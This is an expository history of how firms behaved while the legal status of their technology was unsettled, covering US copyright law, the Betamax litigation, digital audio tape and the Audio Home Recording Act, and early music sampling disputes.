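# How industries behaved while the legal status of their technology was unresolved, from the video recorder to frontier AI

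## What legal limbo is, and what firms can do while it lasts

Legal limbo is the period in which a technology is in commercial use but no court, statute or regulator has settled whether, or on what terms, it is lawful. In the United States, the home video recorder was in legal limbo for nine years, from the launch of Sony's Betamax in 1975 to a Supreme Court ruling in 1984. Search engines copied the web before any judge had approved the practice, and ride-sharing companies carried passengers under laws written for taxis. Companies that train AI models on copyrighted books and articles still have no final ruling from the higher courts.

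Legal limbo includes disputes over the terms on which a firm may operate, but not violations of a clear rule. Nobody doubted that a music streaming service could operate if it paid for the music, but how it should pay songwriters stayed unsettled in the United States for 17 years.

### Why the law arrives late

Legislators write statutes for the technology that exists at the time. Until 2018, a company that wanted to stream songs in the United States had to license the underlying compositions one at a time. That suited an industry that issued tens of thousands of records a year. By the late 2010s, streaming services were receiving that many new tracks every day, according to Rosenblatt and Singer's history of six music technologies, *How Long Does It Take for Copyright Law to Catch Up* (2026).

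Courts cannot resolve a technology's legal status until somebody sues. Around 1980 a federal study found that a fifth of Americans taped music at home, and no American court had yet ruled on whether this was legal. Even when somebody sues, the parties may settle, which gives other firms a model for their own deals but sets no precedent.

Legislatures often wait for the courts. While the challenge to the video recorder was pending, Congress held off on bills that would have exempted home taping or required payment for it, according to the Berkeley copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson (2025) in *Generative AI*. Sometimes legislatures wait as a matter of policy. When Congress wrote fair use, the main US defence for unlicensed copying, into the Copyright Act of 1976, the House committee said it had "no disposition to freeze the doctrine in the statute" during rapid technological change. In its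 report, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 17*, the committee left judges to adapt the doctrine case by case.

Sometimes the interested parties block each other. For most of the twentieth century, American law gave copyright to songs but not to recordings of them. Record labels, music publishers, broadcasters, jukebox makers and the musicians' union all wanted different terms, and a congressional committee reported in 1940 that it could find no way to reconcile them. Congress acted only in 1971, after the spread of bootleg albums had led the labels to focus on stopping unauthorized copies. The new right covered copying and distribution but not airplay, so radio stations would not have to pay for playing records, and they dropped their resistance.

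### How long it lasts

Rosenblatt and Singer measure the delay from when conditions allowed a technology to become a mass medium for music to the last statute or court decision that meaningfully changed the law for that technology. The starting point can be long after the invention. Engineers showed magnetic tape recording to the public in 1935, for example, but Rosenblatt and Singer count home taping from 1966, when Philips put a radio and a cassette recorder in one machine.

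| Technology | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonograph records | 1901, volume manufacture of cylinders and discs | 1971, Sound Recording Act | 70 |
| Radio | 1924, national networks | 1995, Digital Performance Right in Sound Recordings Act | 71 |
| Home taping | 1966, Philips cassette recorder | 1984, *Sony v. Universal* | 18 |
| Digital files | 1999, Napster | 2011, *Capitol v. MP3tunes* | 12 |
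| Interactive streaming | 2001, MusicNet, pressplay and Rhapsody | 2018, Music Modernization Act | 17 |
| User-generated content | 2005, YouTube | 2013, *Viacom v. YouTube* | 8 |

The delays get shorter over the century, though not steadily, and Rosenblatt and Singer caution against drawing conclusions from so few cases. The choice of end dates is a bigger worry than the small sample. For phonograph records in many countries outside the United States, they would end the delay at the Rome Convention, an international treaty of 1961, which makes it 60 years. For user-generated content in the European Union, they give either 14 years, ending with the copyright directive of 2019, or 19 years, ending in 2024, when all the member states had written the directive into national law.

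Radio is the oddest entry. In 1925, one year into the count, an appeals court held that a broadcast was a public performance of the music, which settled the question for composers. It remains open for labels and recording artists, whom American AM and FM stations still don't pay. The count ends with the 1995 statute, which covered only digital radio, because so much listening has moved there since. The entries for digital files and user-generated content look uncertain for another reason. Both counts end with a trial judge's ruling, but in March 2026 the Supreme Court changed the rules on when an online service is liable for what its users do. If that counts as a meaningful change, digital files have taken 27 years, not 12.

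Some of these disputes also ended without a clear legal answer. Rosenblatt and Singer point out that copyright owners tend to stop pressing for legal remedies once their revenue moves to newer technology, as it did from cassettes to compact discs and later from downloads to streaming. The delays in the table therefore partly reflect how long anyone still cared about the dispute. Even so, the shortest is eight years, and few firms can put off a decision about a new product for that long.

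### The copyright law behind the disputes

Most of the older disputes, and the current one over AI training data, arose under US copyright law. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?*, the copyright owner's exclusive rights include reproducing the work, preparing derivative works, distributing copies and performing the work in public. Anyone else who does these things needs permission or a defence.

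Fair use is the most important defence. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copyrighted work; how much of the work the user took; and the effect on the work's potential market or value. The House committee conceded in 1976 that no general definition was possible and that each case would have to be decided on its own facts. A company with a new product can therefore only estimate the odds that a court will find its use fair.

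How much a firm in legal limbo could lose depends largely on statutory damages, which a court may award without proof of loss. Under section 504 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17* (2024), a copyright owner may choose an award of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed. The ceiling rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the floor drops to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know that it was infringing. Damages are counted per work, not per copy, so a firm that makes a million copies of one song owes one award. A firm that infringes the copyright in 10,000 songs owes at least $7.5 million in the ordinary case and up to $1.5 billion if the infringement was wilful. Courts must waive statutory damages for nonprofit schools, libraries and archives, and their staff, that reasonably believed their copying was fair use, but commercial firms get no such waiver.

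Makers of devices and platforms usually copy nothing themselves, so the legal risk they face is secondary liability, meaning liability for helping or inducing others to infringe. The Copyright Act sets no standard for it, and judges developed the doctrine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). One form applies to businesses that profit directly from infringement they could have stopped. The rules for the other, contributory infringement, have changed with the technology. In 1984 the Supreme Court protected sellers of any device "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", including the video recorder. In 2005 it held the file-sharing company Grokster liable for actively encouraging its users to infringe. In March 2026, in *Cox v. Sony*, it threw out a $1 billion verdict against an internet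 provider that had kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. Knowing about the infringement is no longer enough to make a provider liable; it must have induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

Since 1998, a statutory safe harbor has also shielded online services from liability if they meet set conditions. To qualify, a service that hosts users' material must take down infringing items when the owner gives notice and have a policy of terminating repeat infringers. Compliance is optional, and Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result in *Cox* but not the reasoning, wrote that internet providers now have little reason to comply.

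Congress can also create a compulsory licence, a legal right to use a work without the owner's consent at a rate set by law. The first one in American copyright grew out of a dispute over the player piano. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that a piano roll was not a copy of the song punched into it, because a copy had to be something a person could read, so the makers of rolls owed composers nothing. Congress responded with the Copyright Act of 1909, which gave composers rights over mechanical reproductions of their music but let anyone make them for a royalty fixed in the statute.

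### Four ways to behave

A firm in legal limbo can hold back, grow fast, buy licences or lobby. Holding back and buying licences are both kinds of self-restraint, in which a firm delays, limits or licenses an activity that the law has not clearly forbidden.

Restraint can mean limiting use of a technology rather than avoiding it. In March 1976, while Congress was still considering the new Copyright Act, groups representing American schools, authors and publishers agreed on how much a teacher could photocopy for a class. A teacher could copy a whole poem of fewer than 250 words, or an extract of up to 1,000 words or a tenth of a longer prose work, whichever was less. The agreement described these limits as a minimum of fair use and left open how much further a teacher could go.

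A firm can buy certainty by taking a licence, though sometimes it turns out not to have needed one. By 2011 Amazon, Apple and Google all let customers store their music files online and play them on any device, but only Apple had a licence from the music companies to do so. That year a New York judge ruled, in a case against a smaller service called MP3tunes, that the safe harbor covered such storage. After the ruling, a company could safely offer the feature without a separate licence.

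A company that grows fast gains users and revenue, and people come to depend on it, which makes a later ban more disruptive. Google scanned millions of library books without asking their authors, and Samuelson notes that everyone was already using its book search by the time the courts ruled on fair use in the 2010s. Some businesses make changing the law a significant part of their plan from the start, a strategy the legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry call regulatory entrepreneurship.

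Lobbying works best for an industry with companies all over the country. For decades federal rules stopped any company from owning more than seven American radio stations, so ownership spread across the country, and most stations still belong to small and medium-sized businesses. The recording industry is mainly in New York, Tennessee, California and Florida. Whenever Congress considers making AM and FM stations pay for the records they play, far more members of Congress hear from a local broadcaster than from a label. Rosenblatt and Singer think this is the main reason stations are still exempt from paying.

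Few firms stick to one of these approaches. The streaming companies licensed recordings from the labels from the start, but for a decade and a half they grew while relying on a faulty system for paying songwriters. After writers and publishers sued, Spotify settled with the publishers' trade association in 2016. The streaming services' association then worked out a bill with the same publishers, which Congress passed as the Music Modernization Act of 2018.

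### To launch or to wait

An invented example shows how a firm might choose between launching and waiting. Suppose a product is worth 100 to its maker if it is lawful, the chance of losing in court is 0.4, and a loss would cost 150 in damages. If the firm launches now, its expected gain is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150 = 0. If it waits for the ruling, rivals and lost time reduce the product's value to 40, which the firm collects only if the ruling is favourable. Its expected gain is then 0.6 × 40 = 24, so it waits.

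With damages of 50, launching yields 60 − 20 = 40, and the firm goes ahead. It would break even at damages of 150. Only the penalty differs between these versions; the product and the merits of the legal case are the same. This may also help explain why start-ups so often move first. A company with assets of 50 cannot pay more than 50, whatever the court awards, while a large company could have to pay the full 150.

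If damages are again 150 but growth itself lowers the chance of losing from 0.4 to 0.2, launching yields 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 50, twice what waiting does. Growth can have this effect because it increases the number of people an adverse decision would affect. About 5 million American households owned video recorders by the time the Supreme Court heard the studios' challenge. Samuelson points out that, on the studios' theory, everyone who taped a programme without permission was an infringer. A judge may hesitate to reach that conclusion, and legislators answer to those households as voters.

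Growth can backfire, though, because statutory damages increase with each additional work. If expansion cut the chance of losing to 0.2 but tripled the damages to 450, launching would have an expected value of 80 − 90 = −10, and the firm would do better to wait.

A licence gives the firm 100 minus the fee, whatever the court decides. With damages at 150 and the original odds, the firm should be willing to pay up to 76 for one, even though there is a 60 per cent chance that it doesn't need it. This calculation leaves out legal fees, the chance of a settlement and uncertainty about the odds, among other things. But it explains why two sensible firms with the same legal advice can make opposite choices.

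### How a habit becomes law

Whichever course firms take, their practices tend to become established. An interim norm is a practice that firms follow during legal limbo without being legally required to. Codification is the adoption of that norm into a statute, regulation or court ruling. Courts can codify a norm by treating custom as consent. If website owners have a well-known way to refuse copying and do not use it, a judge may infer an implied licence, which is permission inferred from conduct. A judge can also treat custom as evidence, for instance of what people in a trade consider fair.

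Legislators sometimes copy what firms did while the law was unsettled. From 2001 the early streaming services relied on the Harry Fox Agency, a long-established clearing house for song rights, to match recordings to songs and pay the publishers. The Music Modernization Act gave that work to a single collective for all the services, and the collective chose the same agency as its first database provider. Regulators can also write rules to fit firms that are already operating, as they did for ride-sharing in much of the United States.

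The remaining route is the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market. Courts may count harm to a licensing market, meaning an actual or likely trade in permissions for the use in question. In the 1970s publishers lost a case over librarians at the National Institutes of Health who photocopied journal articles for researchers. Publishers later set up the Copyright Clearance Center to sell licences for such copying. When scientists at the oil company Texaco copied articles in a similar way, a court ruled against the company, in part because it could now buy a licence. The cases also differed in that Texaco was a commercial firm and the NIH a public body.

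Samuelson calls this reasoning circular, because a publisher's willingness to sell a licence does not show that anyone needs one. Several courts have agreed. Where courts do not, firms that buy licences as a precaution help create the evidence that licences were required. The legal scholar James Gibson named this loop doctrinal feedback.

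## Home recording: the video recorder and digital audio tape, 1975 to 1992

Sony put the Betamax video recorder on sale in November 1975 without buying a licence or asking the film studios for permission. It kept selling the machine through more than seven years of litigation and won in the Supreme Court. In the late 1980s Sony had a digital audio tape recorder ready that could copy a compact disc with no loss of sound quality. But Sony and the other Japanese manufacturers delayed selling these recorders in the United States for three years. They agreed to fit a chip that limited copying, and in 1992 they accepted a federal levy on every machine.

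The manufacturers changed their approach even though the law had by then moved in their favour. The 1984 ruling protected companies that sold devices with substantial lawful uses, and digital audio tape plainly had some. They changed mostly because Sony needed something from the record companies that it had never needed from the film studios.

### The case against the Betamax

Sony's Betamax had its own tuner, so it could record one channel while the family watched another, and a timer that could start recording when nobody was home. Owners could also fast-forward through the advertisements that paid for the programmes. In 1976 Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued. They claimed that people who taped their films from television were infringing copyright, and that Sony was liable for selling them the recorders. They asked for damages, Sony's profits and an order stopping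 the manufacture and sale of the Betamax, but sought nothing from viewers. Universal planned to seek statutory damages, according to Samuelson.

Video recorder ownership grew while the suit went through the courts. A Congressional Research Service briefing (Wallace 1984, in *Copyright Law*) puts the number at about 3 million in 1981. The 1983 figures come from Sony's lawyers, who gave them to the Supreme Court. The two earliest entries are rough and are based on the electronics industry's sales counts.

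| Stage of the case | Outcome | Recorders in American homes |
|---|---|---|
| Suit filed, 1976 | | Tens of thousands |
| Trial ruling, October 1979 | For Sony | About 1 million |
| Appeal ruling, October 1981 | For the studios | About 3 million |
| First Supreme Court argument, January 1983 | No decision | More than 5 million |
| Second argument, October 1983 | For Sony in January 1984, by 5 votes to 4 | About 9.5 million by the end of 1983 |

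The last figure was roughly a tenth of American households with a television.

Sony and the studios suing it each surveyed several hundred Betamax owners in 1978. Justice John Paul Stevens summarised the results in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios* (1984). Most owners mainly used the machine for time-shifting, recording a programme to watch once later and then erase. In the studios' survey, about three-quarters of owners did this at least half the time. A substantial number had also built up libraries of tapes, which were a greater threat to the studios because a household that owns a film on tape may skip the repeat broadcast. But more than 80 per cent of owners in Sony's survey watched at least as much ordinary television as they had before buying the machine, and the studios offered no evidence that viewing had fallen.

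The studios picked William Griffiths, a client of their law firm, as their example of a recorder owner and named him as a defendant, but his testimony did not help them. He said he had meant to build a tape library but found it too expensive, and he was erasing old tapes to reuse them.

Sony also looked for copyright owners who did not object to home recording. Representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified that they had no objection to the recording of sport, which made up 7.3 per cent of all Betamax recording. Fred Rogers, the host of the children's programme *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, did not object either.

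The trial judge, Warren Ferguson, ruled for Sony. Congress had first given sound recordings copyright protection in 1971, and he concluded from the record of that debate that legislators did not mean to stop home taping, partly because enforcement would have invaded people's privacy. He thought the Copyright Act of 1976 kept this exemption and that it covered video as well. He also held that home taping was fair use even without the exemption.

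Three appeals judges reversed nearly all of this in 1981. They found no exemption for home video in the 1976 Act, which treats sound recordings and audiovisual works as separate categories. They also held that fair use did not cover a copy that served the same purpose as the original broadcast. They told Ferguson to work out a remedy and suggested something like a compulsory licence. Universal promptly filed a second suit against some 50 other suppliers.

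No remedy took effect, because the Supreme Court took up the case first. Sony and its rivals kept selling recorders, and the number in American homes roughly tripled between the appeals court's ruling and the Supreme Court's.

### The fight in Congress

The appeal ruling implied that some 3 million households were breaking the law. In response, Senator Dennis DeConcini and Representative Stanford Parris introduced bills within two days to exempt private video taping. Manufacturers formed a lobby, the Home Recording Rights Coalition, within about a month, according to *Legal Realism in Action* (Menell and Nimmer, 2007), a study by two copyright scholars of what followed the case.

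The studios' trade body, the Motion Picture Association of America, backed rival proposals by Senator Charles Mathias and Representative Don Edwards. These would also exempt viewers, but manufacturers and importers would pay a royalty on every recorder and blank tape. A federal body, the Copyright Royalty Tribunal, would set the rate and distribute the money. This was a compulsory licence like the one Congress created for piano rolls in 1909. The record companies joined the campaign, and by March 1982 the proposals covered audio recorders too.

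That April, Jack Valenti, the association's president, told a House subcommittee that the video recorder was to the film producer and the public "as the Boston strangler is to the woman home alone". The bill he supported would have left the machine on sale at a somewhat higher price. Valenti called it a compromise, and argued that exempting home taping without any payment would take the studios' property in breach of the Fifth Amendment.

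Charles Ferris, a lawyer and former head of the Federal Communications Commission, spoke for the coalition. He argued that the main purpose of copyright is to give the public access to creative work, that video recorders widened access, and that the trial judge had found no harm to weigh against this. The economist Nina Cornell warned that collecting and distributing the royalties would need a costly new federal programme. Eugene Kummel, who chaired the advertising agency McCann-Erickson, said that most people would not cut commercials from their recordings and that advertisers would keep paying for audiences that included people who taped programmes. His evidence mattered because the studios' television income ultimately came from advertising.

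In 1976 the studios asked a court to take the video recorder off the market. By the time of the Court's decision, Wallace could report a consensus that nobody wanted to forbid home taping and that the argument was over payment. The users and revenue built up before the law was settled had visibly changed what the copyright owners asked for.

They did not get the payment either. Lobbyists on both sides expected Congress to pass something in 1982, but the Supreme Court's decision to hear the case relieved the pressure on Congress to act. Mathias and Edwards tried again in January 1983 with a bill for a royalty that the parties would negotiate, with binding arbitration if they could not agree. That bill also stalled.

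The studios also wanted control over video rental. The first sale doctrine lets anyone who buys a copy of a work rent it out or resell it, so a shop could buy one cassette and keep all the rental income. At a high price only the shops bought cassettes, and when a studio cut the price, the shops paid less but charged the same rental fees. The record companies had a similar complaint, and in 1984 Congress banned commercial record rental but left video rental alone.

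Menell and Nimmer attribute the different outcomes to how people used the two products. Record shops rented out albums for $0.99 to $2.50 and often sold blank cassettes too. One advertised, "Never, ever buy another record." Most people who rented a record taped it. People who rented a film usually watched it once, and few of them would have paid $30 or $40 to own it. The video shops also had a large national association by then, which the coalition had helped to mobilise. Its members were spread across a great many congressional districts, like the radio stations that have avoided paying for records.

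### What the Court decided, and whether the owners' numbers swayed it

Stevens first had to decide when the seller of a copying machine is liable for what buyers do with it. Sony's contact with its customers ended at the sale, so any liability had to rest on its knowing that some of them would infringe. He found no precedent for that in copyright and borrowed a rule from patent law. A patent owner cannot sue over the sale of an ordinary article of commerce that has substantial uses outside the patent, because such a suit would give the owner control over a product the patent does not cover. He concluded that sellers of copying equipment should have the same protection if their product is capable of substantial non-infringing uses. In the 2005 *Grokster* case, the Court narrowed this rule for companies that encourage infringement.

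Stevens then found two such uses for the Betamax. One was taping programmes whose owners, such as the sports leagues, did not object. The other was time-shifting, which he held to be fair use even for Universal's and Disney's own films, because it was private and non-commercial and the viewer could have watched the whole programme free of charge. Since the use was non-commercial, the studios had to prove harm or a likelihood of it, and the trial judge had found that they had proved neither. He did not decide whether building a library of tapes was also fair use, and that omission became important for digital audio tape.

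Stevens's argument does not depend on how many people owned recorders. He comes closest to that point near the end, where he remarks that nothing in the Copyright Act suggested that the elected representatives of millions of television viewers had outlawed home taping or the recorders.

The justices' private papers show that the Court at first meant to rule for the studios. According to the copyright lawyer William Patry (2005), in *Justice Blackmun and Sony*, Justice Harry Blackmun had a six-to-three majority after the January 1983 argument and began writing the majority opinion, but he ended up writing the dissent. Band (2026), in *Three Decades of Supreme Court Copyright Decisions*, which draws on the files of eight justices, calls the final outcome "anything but inevitable".

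The number of owners probably helped Sony to get a hearing. In May 1982 a clerk to Justice Sandra Day O'Connor listed "the use of VTR's by millions of Americans" among the reasons for the Court to take the case, but on balance advised against it because Congress might solve the problem first. The memo appears in *The O'Connor Papers*, published by the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology-policy site, after her files opened in 2024. O'Connor voted to hear the case anyway, as did Blackmun, though he agreed with the appeals court. The case received the minimum four votes, so the ruling against Sony would have stood if either had voted no.

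Patry thinks Congress would then have stepped in. Several bills were ready, and a levy on recorders and tapes would have been a likely compromise.

The number of recorder owners did less to decide the vote than a disagreement about evidence. Sony's lawyer had told the justices at the first argument that more than 5 million owners would be at the mercy of copyright holders, but a majority still sided with the studios. That majority broke up over the evidence of harm. In June 1983 a colleague wrote to Blackmun about his draft. Patry does not name her, but the other account indicates that she was O'Connor. She was willing to find that home taping was not fair use, but she wanted him to respect the trial judge's finding that the studios had shown no harm. She then pressed him to adopt the patent-law test. Blackmun made some changes, but he would not put the burden of proving harm on the copyright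 owner or bring the patent rule into copyright "lock, stock, and barrel".

Blackmun first lost Justice William Brennan's vote. On June 28 he also gave up on Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's, writing in a note that "Five votes are not that important to me" where legal principle was involved. Justice Lewis Powell had wavered earlier for a different reason. He wrote that Stevens's argument that a single copy for home use was fair was new to him and made the question harder, but he eventually voted with Blackmun.

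Some evidence points the other way. One reason Stevens gave his colleagues in 1983 was that the Court should hesitate to turn millions of people into lawbreakers without fair warning. But he had favoured Sony from the start, the published opinion left this reason out, and nothing in Patry's account suggests that it won anyone over. Justices do not write down every worry, and ownership nearly doubled between the two arguments, so the papers cannot rule out a larger effect.

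Sony won on evidence that predated most of the video recorder's growth. The surveys dated from 1978, when perhaps one home in a hundred had a recorder, too few to have reduced the studios' income much. In 1984 the Court applied the resulting finding of little harm to a market about ten times the size. A trial in 1983 would have had far more taping to examine, but also more evidence of what the studios were starting to earn from cassettes.

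### What home video earned the studios

Sony won the lawsuit, but VHS, which JVC had introduced a year after the Betamax, became the standard format, as Rosenblatt and Singer note. Sony had borne most of the industry's legal risk, and its competitors made most of the later sales.

The studios did better than their witnesses had predicted. Menell and Nimmer report that little more than a decade after the ruling, videotape sales and rentals were bringing in more than the box office. Meanwhile, home taping declined. A 1991 newspaper report they cite found that 11 per cent of households with recorders did more than half of all taping.

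A ruling for the studios would not necessarily have cost them this income, since they might have earned it from other products. Menell and Nimmer consider alternatives such as machines that only played tapes, or recorders sold under licence, and think consumers would have been much slower to buy either. That seems right, since people bought recorders to tape television and then found they could rent films, but it remains a guess about a market that never existed.

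### Digital audio tape: the manufacturers wait

Record companies had disliked home taping since the 1960s, but they never sued the makers of cassette recorders in the United States. They earned a great deal from selling music on cassettes, and the recorders had obvious lawful uses, such as dictation. After 1984 the Sony ruling was a further obstacle. In Britain, record companies did sue over Amstrad's twin-deck cassette recorder, but the House of Lords ruled for the manufacturer in 1988. The law blog TechnoLlama treats that case as a close parallel to Sony's.

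American record labels asked Congress for a levy on home recording. In 1983 their chief economic witness, Alan Greenspan, then a private consultant and later chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned that the industry itself was at risk. At a 1985 hearing Senator Howard Metzenbaum asked the labels to substantiate their losses, but they could not show any fall in revenue. Over the next few years the compact disc brought them record profits. Australia and much of Europe adopted levies on recording equipment or tape, but Congress did not.

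Digital audio tape gave the labels a stronger argument against home copying. Each generation of analogue cassette copies sounds a little worse than the last, which limits how far copies can spread. Digital copies stay identical to the source, even when they are made from other copies. In 1986, before the machines were on sale, Stanley Gortikov of the Recording Industry Association of America called the technology "an assassination in the making". The labels vowed to keep it out of American homes unless it came with limits on copying.

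The record labels both lobbied Congress and pressured the manufacturers. A 1987 bill would have banned imports of digital audio tape recorders for a year unless they carried a chip to block the recording of copyrighted music. The bill stalled, but the labels' threats to sue kept the recorders out of American shops. Sony started selling them in Japan in 1987 but not in the United States until 1990.

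Sony held back on digital audio tape even though it had won a Supreme Court ruling on very similar facts in 1984. Menell and Nimmer think Sony had the better legal argument. Musicians could use digital audio tape recorders for their own work, and someone who owned a disc could copy it to play on another machine. But the ruling did not make Sony safe. Most video owners watched a tape once and reused it, whereas people who taped music wanted to keep it, and the court had not decided whether building a library of recordings was legal. A lawsuit would also have been expensive even for the winner.

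Sony's business had also changed. It bought CBS Records in 1988 and a Hollywood studio in 1989, which gave it a financial interest on both sides of any copyright dispute. Menell and Nimmer suggest this partly explains its caution.

The labels' control over the supply of music probably mattered more. A video recorder was useful immediately, because broadcasters sent programmes over the air and the studios could not withhold them from Betamax owners alone. A new music format needs albums, but the labels refused to license their recordings for digital audio tape, and no court ruling on copying could have forced them to. Sony was left with a machine that could copy music but had almost nothing new to play.

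Digital recording had also made a compromise possible, because a chip could control copying by reading and writing markers in the signal itself. At the Betamax trial, an engineer called by the studios had testified that Sony could have built a machine that recorded only programmes whose owners allowed it. Menell and Nimmer judge that no such design was practical then, since it depended on cooperation across the industry and viewers might have got round it. Their companion article, *Unwinding Sony*, argues that the Court should have asked whether a reasonable alternative design existed, as judges do when someone sues over a dangerous product, and that Sony would have won under that test too.

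In 1989 manufacturers and record companies meeting in Athens agreed on a chip that limited digital copying. A recorder with the chip could copy an original disc, but it marked the copy and could not make a digital copy of anything marked. The owner of one disc could still make ten tapes for ten friends, but the friends could not make digital copies of their tapes. If the agreement had held, it would have become an interim norm.

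The Athens agreement quickly ran into trouble because it did not provide the royalties that songwriters and music publishers wanted. After the music side backed away, Sony brought its digital audio tape recorders to the United States in 1990. That July, the songwriter Sammy Cahn and a group of publishers filed a class action against Sony. Sony had fought the video recorder case to judgment, but this time the parties settled after about a year and took their settlement to Congress.

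### The Audio Home Recording Act

Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992, after further bargaining with songwriters, publishers and the societies that collect their royalties. The Act bans making, importing or selling digital audio recorders that lack a system for preventing copies of copies. It codified the concession manufacturers had made in Athens three years earlier and applied it to every firm, including any that had never agreed to it. The affected companies supplied the text.

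The Act also created the levy that Congress had refused the labels for cassettes. Manufacturers and importers pay 2 per cent of the wholesale price of each digital recorder, with a minimum of $1 and a normal maximum of $8, and 3 per cent of the price of blank digital media. The money goes to record companies, performers, songwriters and publishers. In return, consumers got an express immunity from copyright suits for non-commercial home taping of music, on analogue cassettes as well as digital tape. The immunity ended legal uncertainty that dated from the 1960s, and music fans had done nothing to obtain it beyond continuing to tape.

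The manufacturers gave up some of what Sony had won in 1984. The Court had protected any device capable of substantial lawful use, but here Congress outlawed an unrestricted recorder regardless of its uses. Menell and Nimmer see this as part of a pattern in which Congress and the courts have protected copying technology far less than the Sony rule implies. They found only one reported decision in which the rule had protected a technology company from liability, and Congress had effectively overruled it by 2007. Their count makes the rule look weaker than it was because it omits lawsuits that the ruling deterred copyright owners from bringing, such as one against cassette makers.

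The Act turned out to cover very little. Menell and Nimmer call it largely a dead letter, and Rosenblatt and Singer find that its levies and copy controls had almost no effect on the music industry. The main reason is that it left out computers. Samuelson attributes this to lobbying by the computer industry, which wanted no levy on hard drives. Menell and Nimmer add that the music companies had declined to bring computers into the negotiations, when home computers could not store or copy much music. When the labels sued over the Rio, an early portable player, an appeals court held in 1999 that the Act did not cover the player because it took its music from a computer's hard drive.

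### Why the format failed with consumers

Recording studios adopted digital audio tape and businesses used it to back up computers, but it never caught on in the home. The three-year delay may not be the main reason, since Sony sold the recorders in Japan from 1987 and consumers there did not take to them in large numbers either. The comparison is imperfect because the early Japanese machines could not record directly from a compact disc's digital signal. However, Philips's digital compact cassette and Sony's MiniDisc also failed to become mass-market products in the United States, even though both reached American shops around the end of 1992, just after the Act had settled the law.

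Price was a more serious obstacle. The first American machines cost around $900, and Menell and Nimmer think their cost and quality made professional studios the most likely customers. The $8 levy on a $900 recorder added less than 1 per cent to the price, too little to matter.

The compact disc had also reached the market before digital audio tape. Sony and Philips had developed it with the labels' full support, and in 1990, when digital audio tape went on sale in the United States, discs overtook cassettes as the industry's largest source of revenue. People who wanted better sound were already buying their albums on disc. People who wanted to copy music usually had a cassette deck, and Rosenblatt and Singer note that by the late 1970s a moderately priced one could make a tape that sounded close to the original record. Unlike the video recorder, which had let people do something new, digital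 audio tape was a somewhat better way to do something they could already do, and it cost much more.

Consumers had already passed over digital audio tape for nine years when Napster, the first mass-market file-sharing service, appeared in 1999. Rosenblatt and Singer say that internet technologies made the format obsolete, but that may explain only why nobody revived it.

The delay probably had some effect, since it gave the compact disc three more years without a recordable digital rival in American shops. But the labels' refusal to issue albums on digital audio tape probably did more to keep the format out of American homes, and it would have hurt a launch in 1987 just as much as one in 1990.

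## Music sampling: from free borrowing to required licences

In the late 1980s, American record labels were fighting to keep digital audio tape out of people's homes, while some of them were selling albums built from copied pieces of other companies' records. Sampling means using part of an existing recording in a new one. Producers could already do this with tape, but the digital samplers of the 1980s let them store a drum beat or guitar phrase, change its pitch and repeat it under a rapper's voice.

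At first, hardly anyone asked permission to sample a recording. By the mid-1990s the major labels wanted a licence for practically every sample, and they still do. The law has never been that strict. No American court ruled on digital sampling until December 1991, and two federal appeals courts still disagree about whether copying a fraction of a second of a recording infringes copyright.

### Two copyrights in one sound

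A producer who samples a record copies two works, the composition and the recording. The composition is the melody, harmony and words, which a music publisher usually controls. The recording is the particular sounds that the musicians and engineers captured, which a label usually owns. *If We Want Good Music We Need to Let People Sample Freely* (2023), an article from a Fordham University law journal, explains that the producer needs permission for both to "clear" a sample.

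The Sugarhill Gang's "Rapper's Delight" (1979), the first big rap hit, used the bass line of Chic's "Good Times", but the label's own musicians played it, so they copied the composition but not the recording. Under US law the owner of a recording controls only the actual sounds on it, and anyone may imitate them, however closely. Chic's songwriters, Nile Rodgers and Bernard Edwards, threatened to sue over the composition, and the label settled by crediting them as writers.

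### Borrowing first and paying later

Kembrew McLeod and Peter DiCola's *Creative License* (2011), a history of sampling that draws on interviews with musicians, lawyers and executives, dates the golden age of sampling to roughly 1987 to 1992. The rapper KRS-One told a journalist that his group, Boogie Down Productions, cleared nothing on its 1987 album *Criminal Minded*, which sampled the rock band AC/DC. Nobody cleared the many samples in Public Enemy's "Fight the Power" either, though a large studio released the film that featured it and a major label sold the soundtrack. Chuck D, the group's frontman, said clearance wasn't necessary because copyright law "didn't affect us yet".

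The music industry still thought hip-hop was a passing fad, so few copyright owners listened to it. Those who noticed a sample asked for money. The duo EPMD built "Strictly Business" on Eric Clapton's recording of "I Shot the Sheriff". EPMD's Erick Sermon recalls that Clapton wanted $10,000 for it, that the funk musician Roger Troutman wanted $5,000 for another sample, and that the duo paid without being sued.

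As records containing samples sold more, the claims against them grew. A skit on De La Soul's first album, *3 Feet High and Rising* (1989), used about 12 seconds of a 1969 record by the Turtles, and members of the Turtles sued. The parties settled for a reported $1.7 million, though De La Soul have said they paid much less. Labels learned from the settlement how much an uncleared sample on a successful album might cost.

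Some labels had begun to buy permission in advance, and by 1991 Warner Bros. Records had a department for doing so. Early licences were cheap. The law firm McPherson LLP, in *Pick Me Pick Me the New Copyright Lottery*, puts the usual price at a single payment of $500 to $1,000. A label might still license one sample on an album and use another without permission, as Cold Chillin' Records did on an album by the rapper Biz Markie.

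### The ruling that changed the practice

Biz Markie's 1991 album *I Need a Haircut* included a track that used the music and three words of "Alone Again (Naturally)", a 1972 hit by Gilbert O'Sullivan. Markie's lawyer had written to O'Sullivan's brother, who was also his agent, to ask for terms. O'Sullivan refused, but the album came out with the sample on it. O'Sullivan's company sued in New York.

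In *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records* (1991), the defendants admitted the copying, so Judge Kevin Duffy thought the only issue was whether O'Sullivan's company owned the copyrights. He opened his opinion with "Thou shalt not steal", granted a preliminary injunction and referred the defendants to federal prosecutors, who brought no charges. He cited no case law and did not discuss fair use. Falstrom (1994), in *Thou Shalt Not Steal*, called the opinion "devoid of reasoning or precedent" and complained that musicians had learned nothing from it about which sampling was legal.

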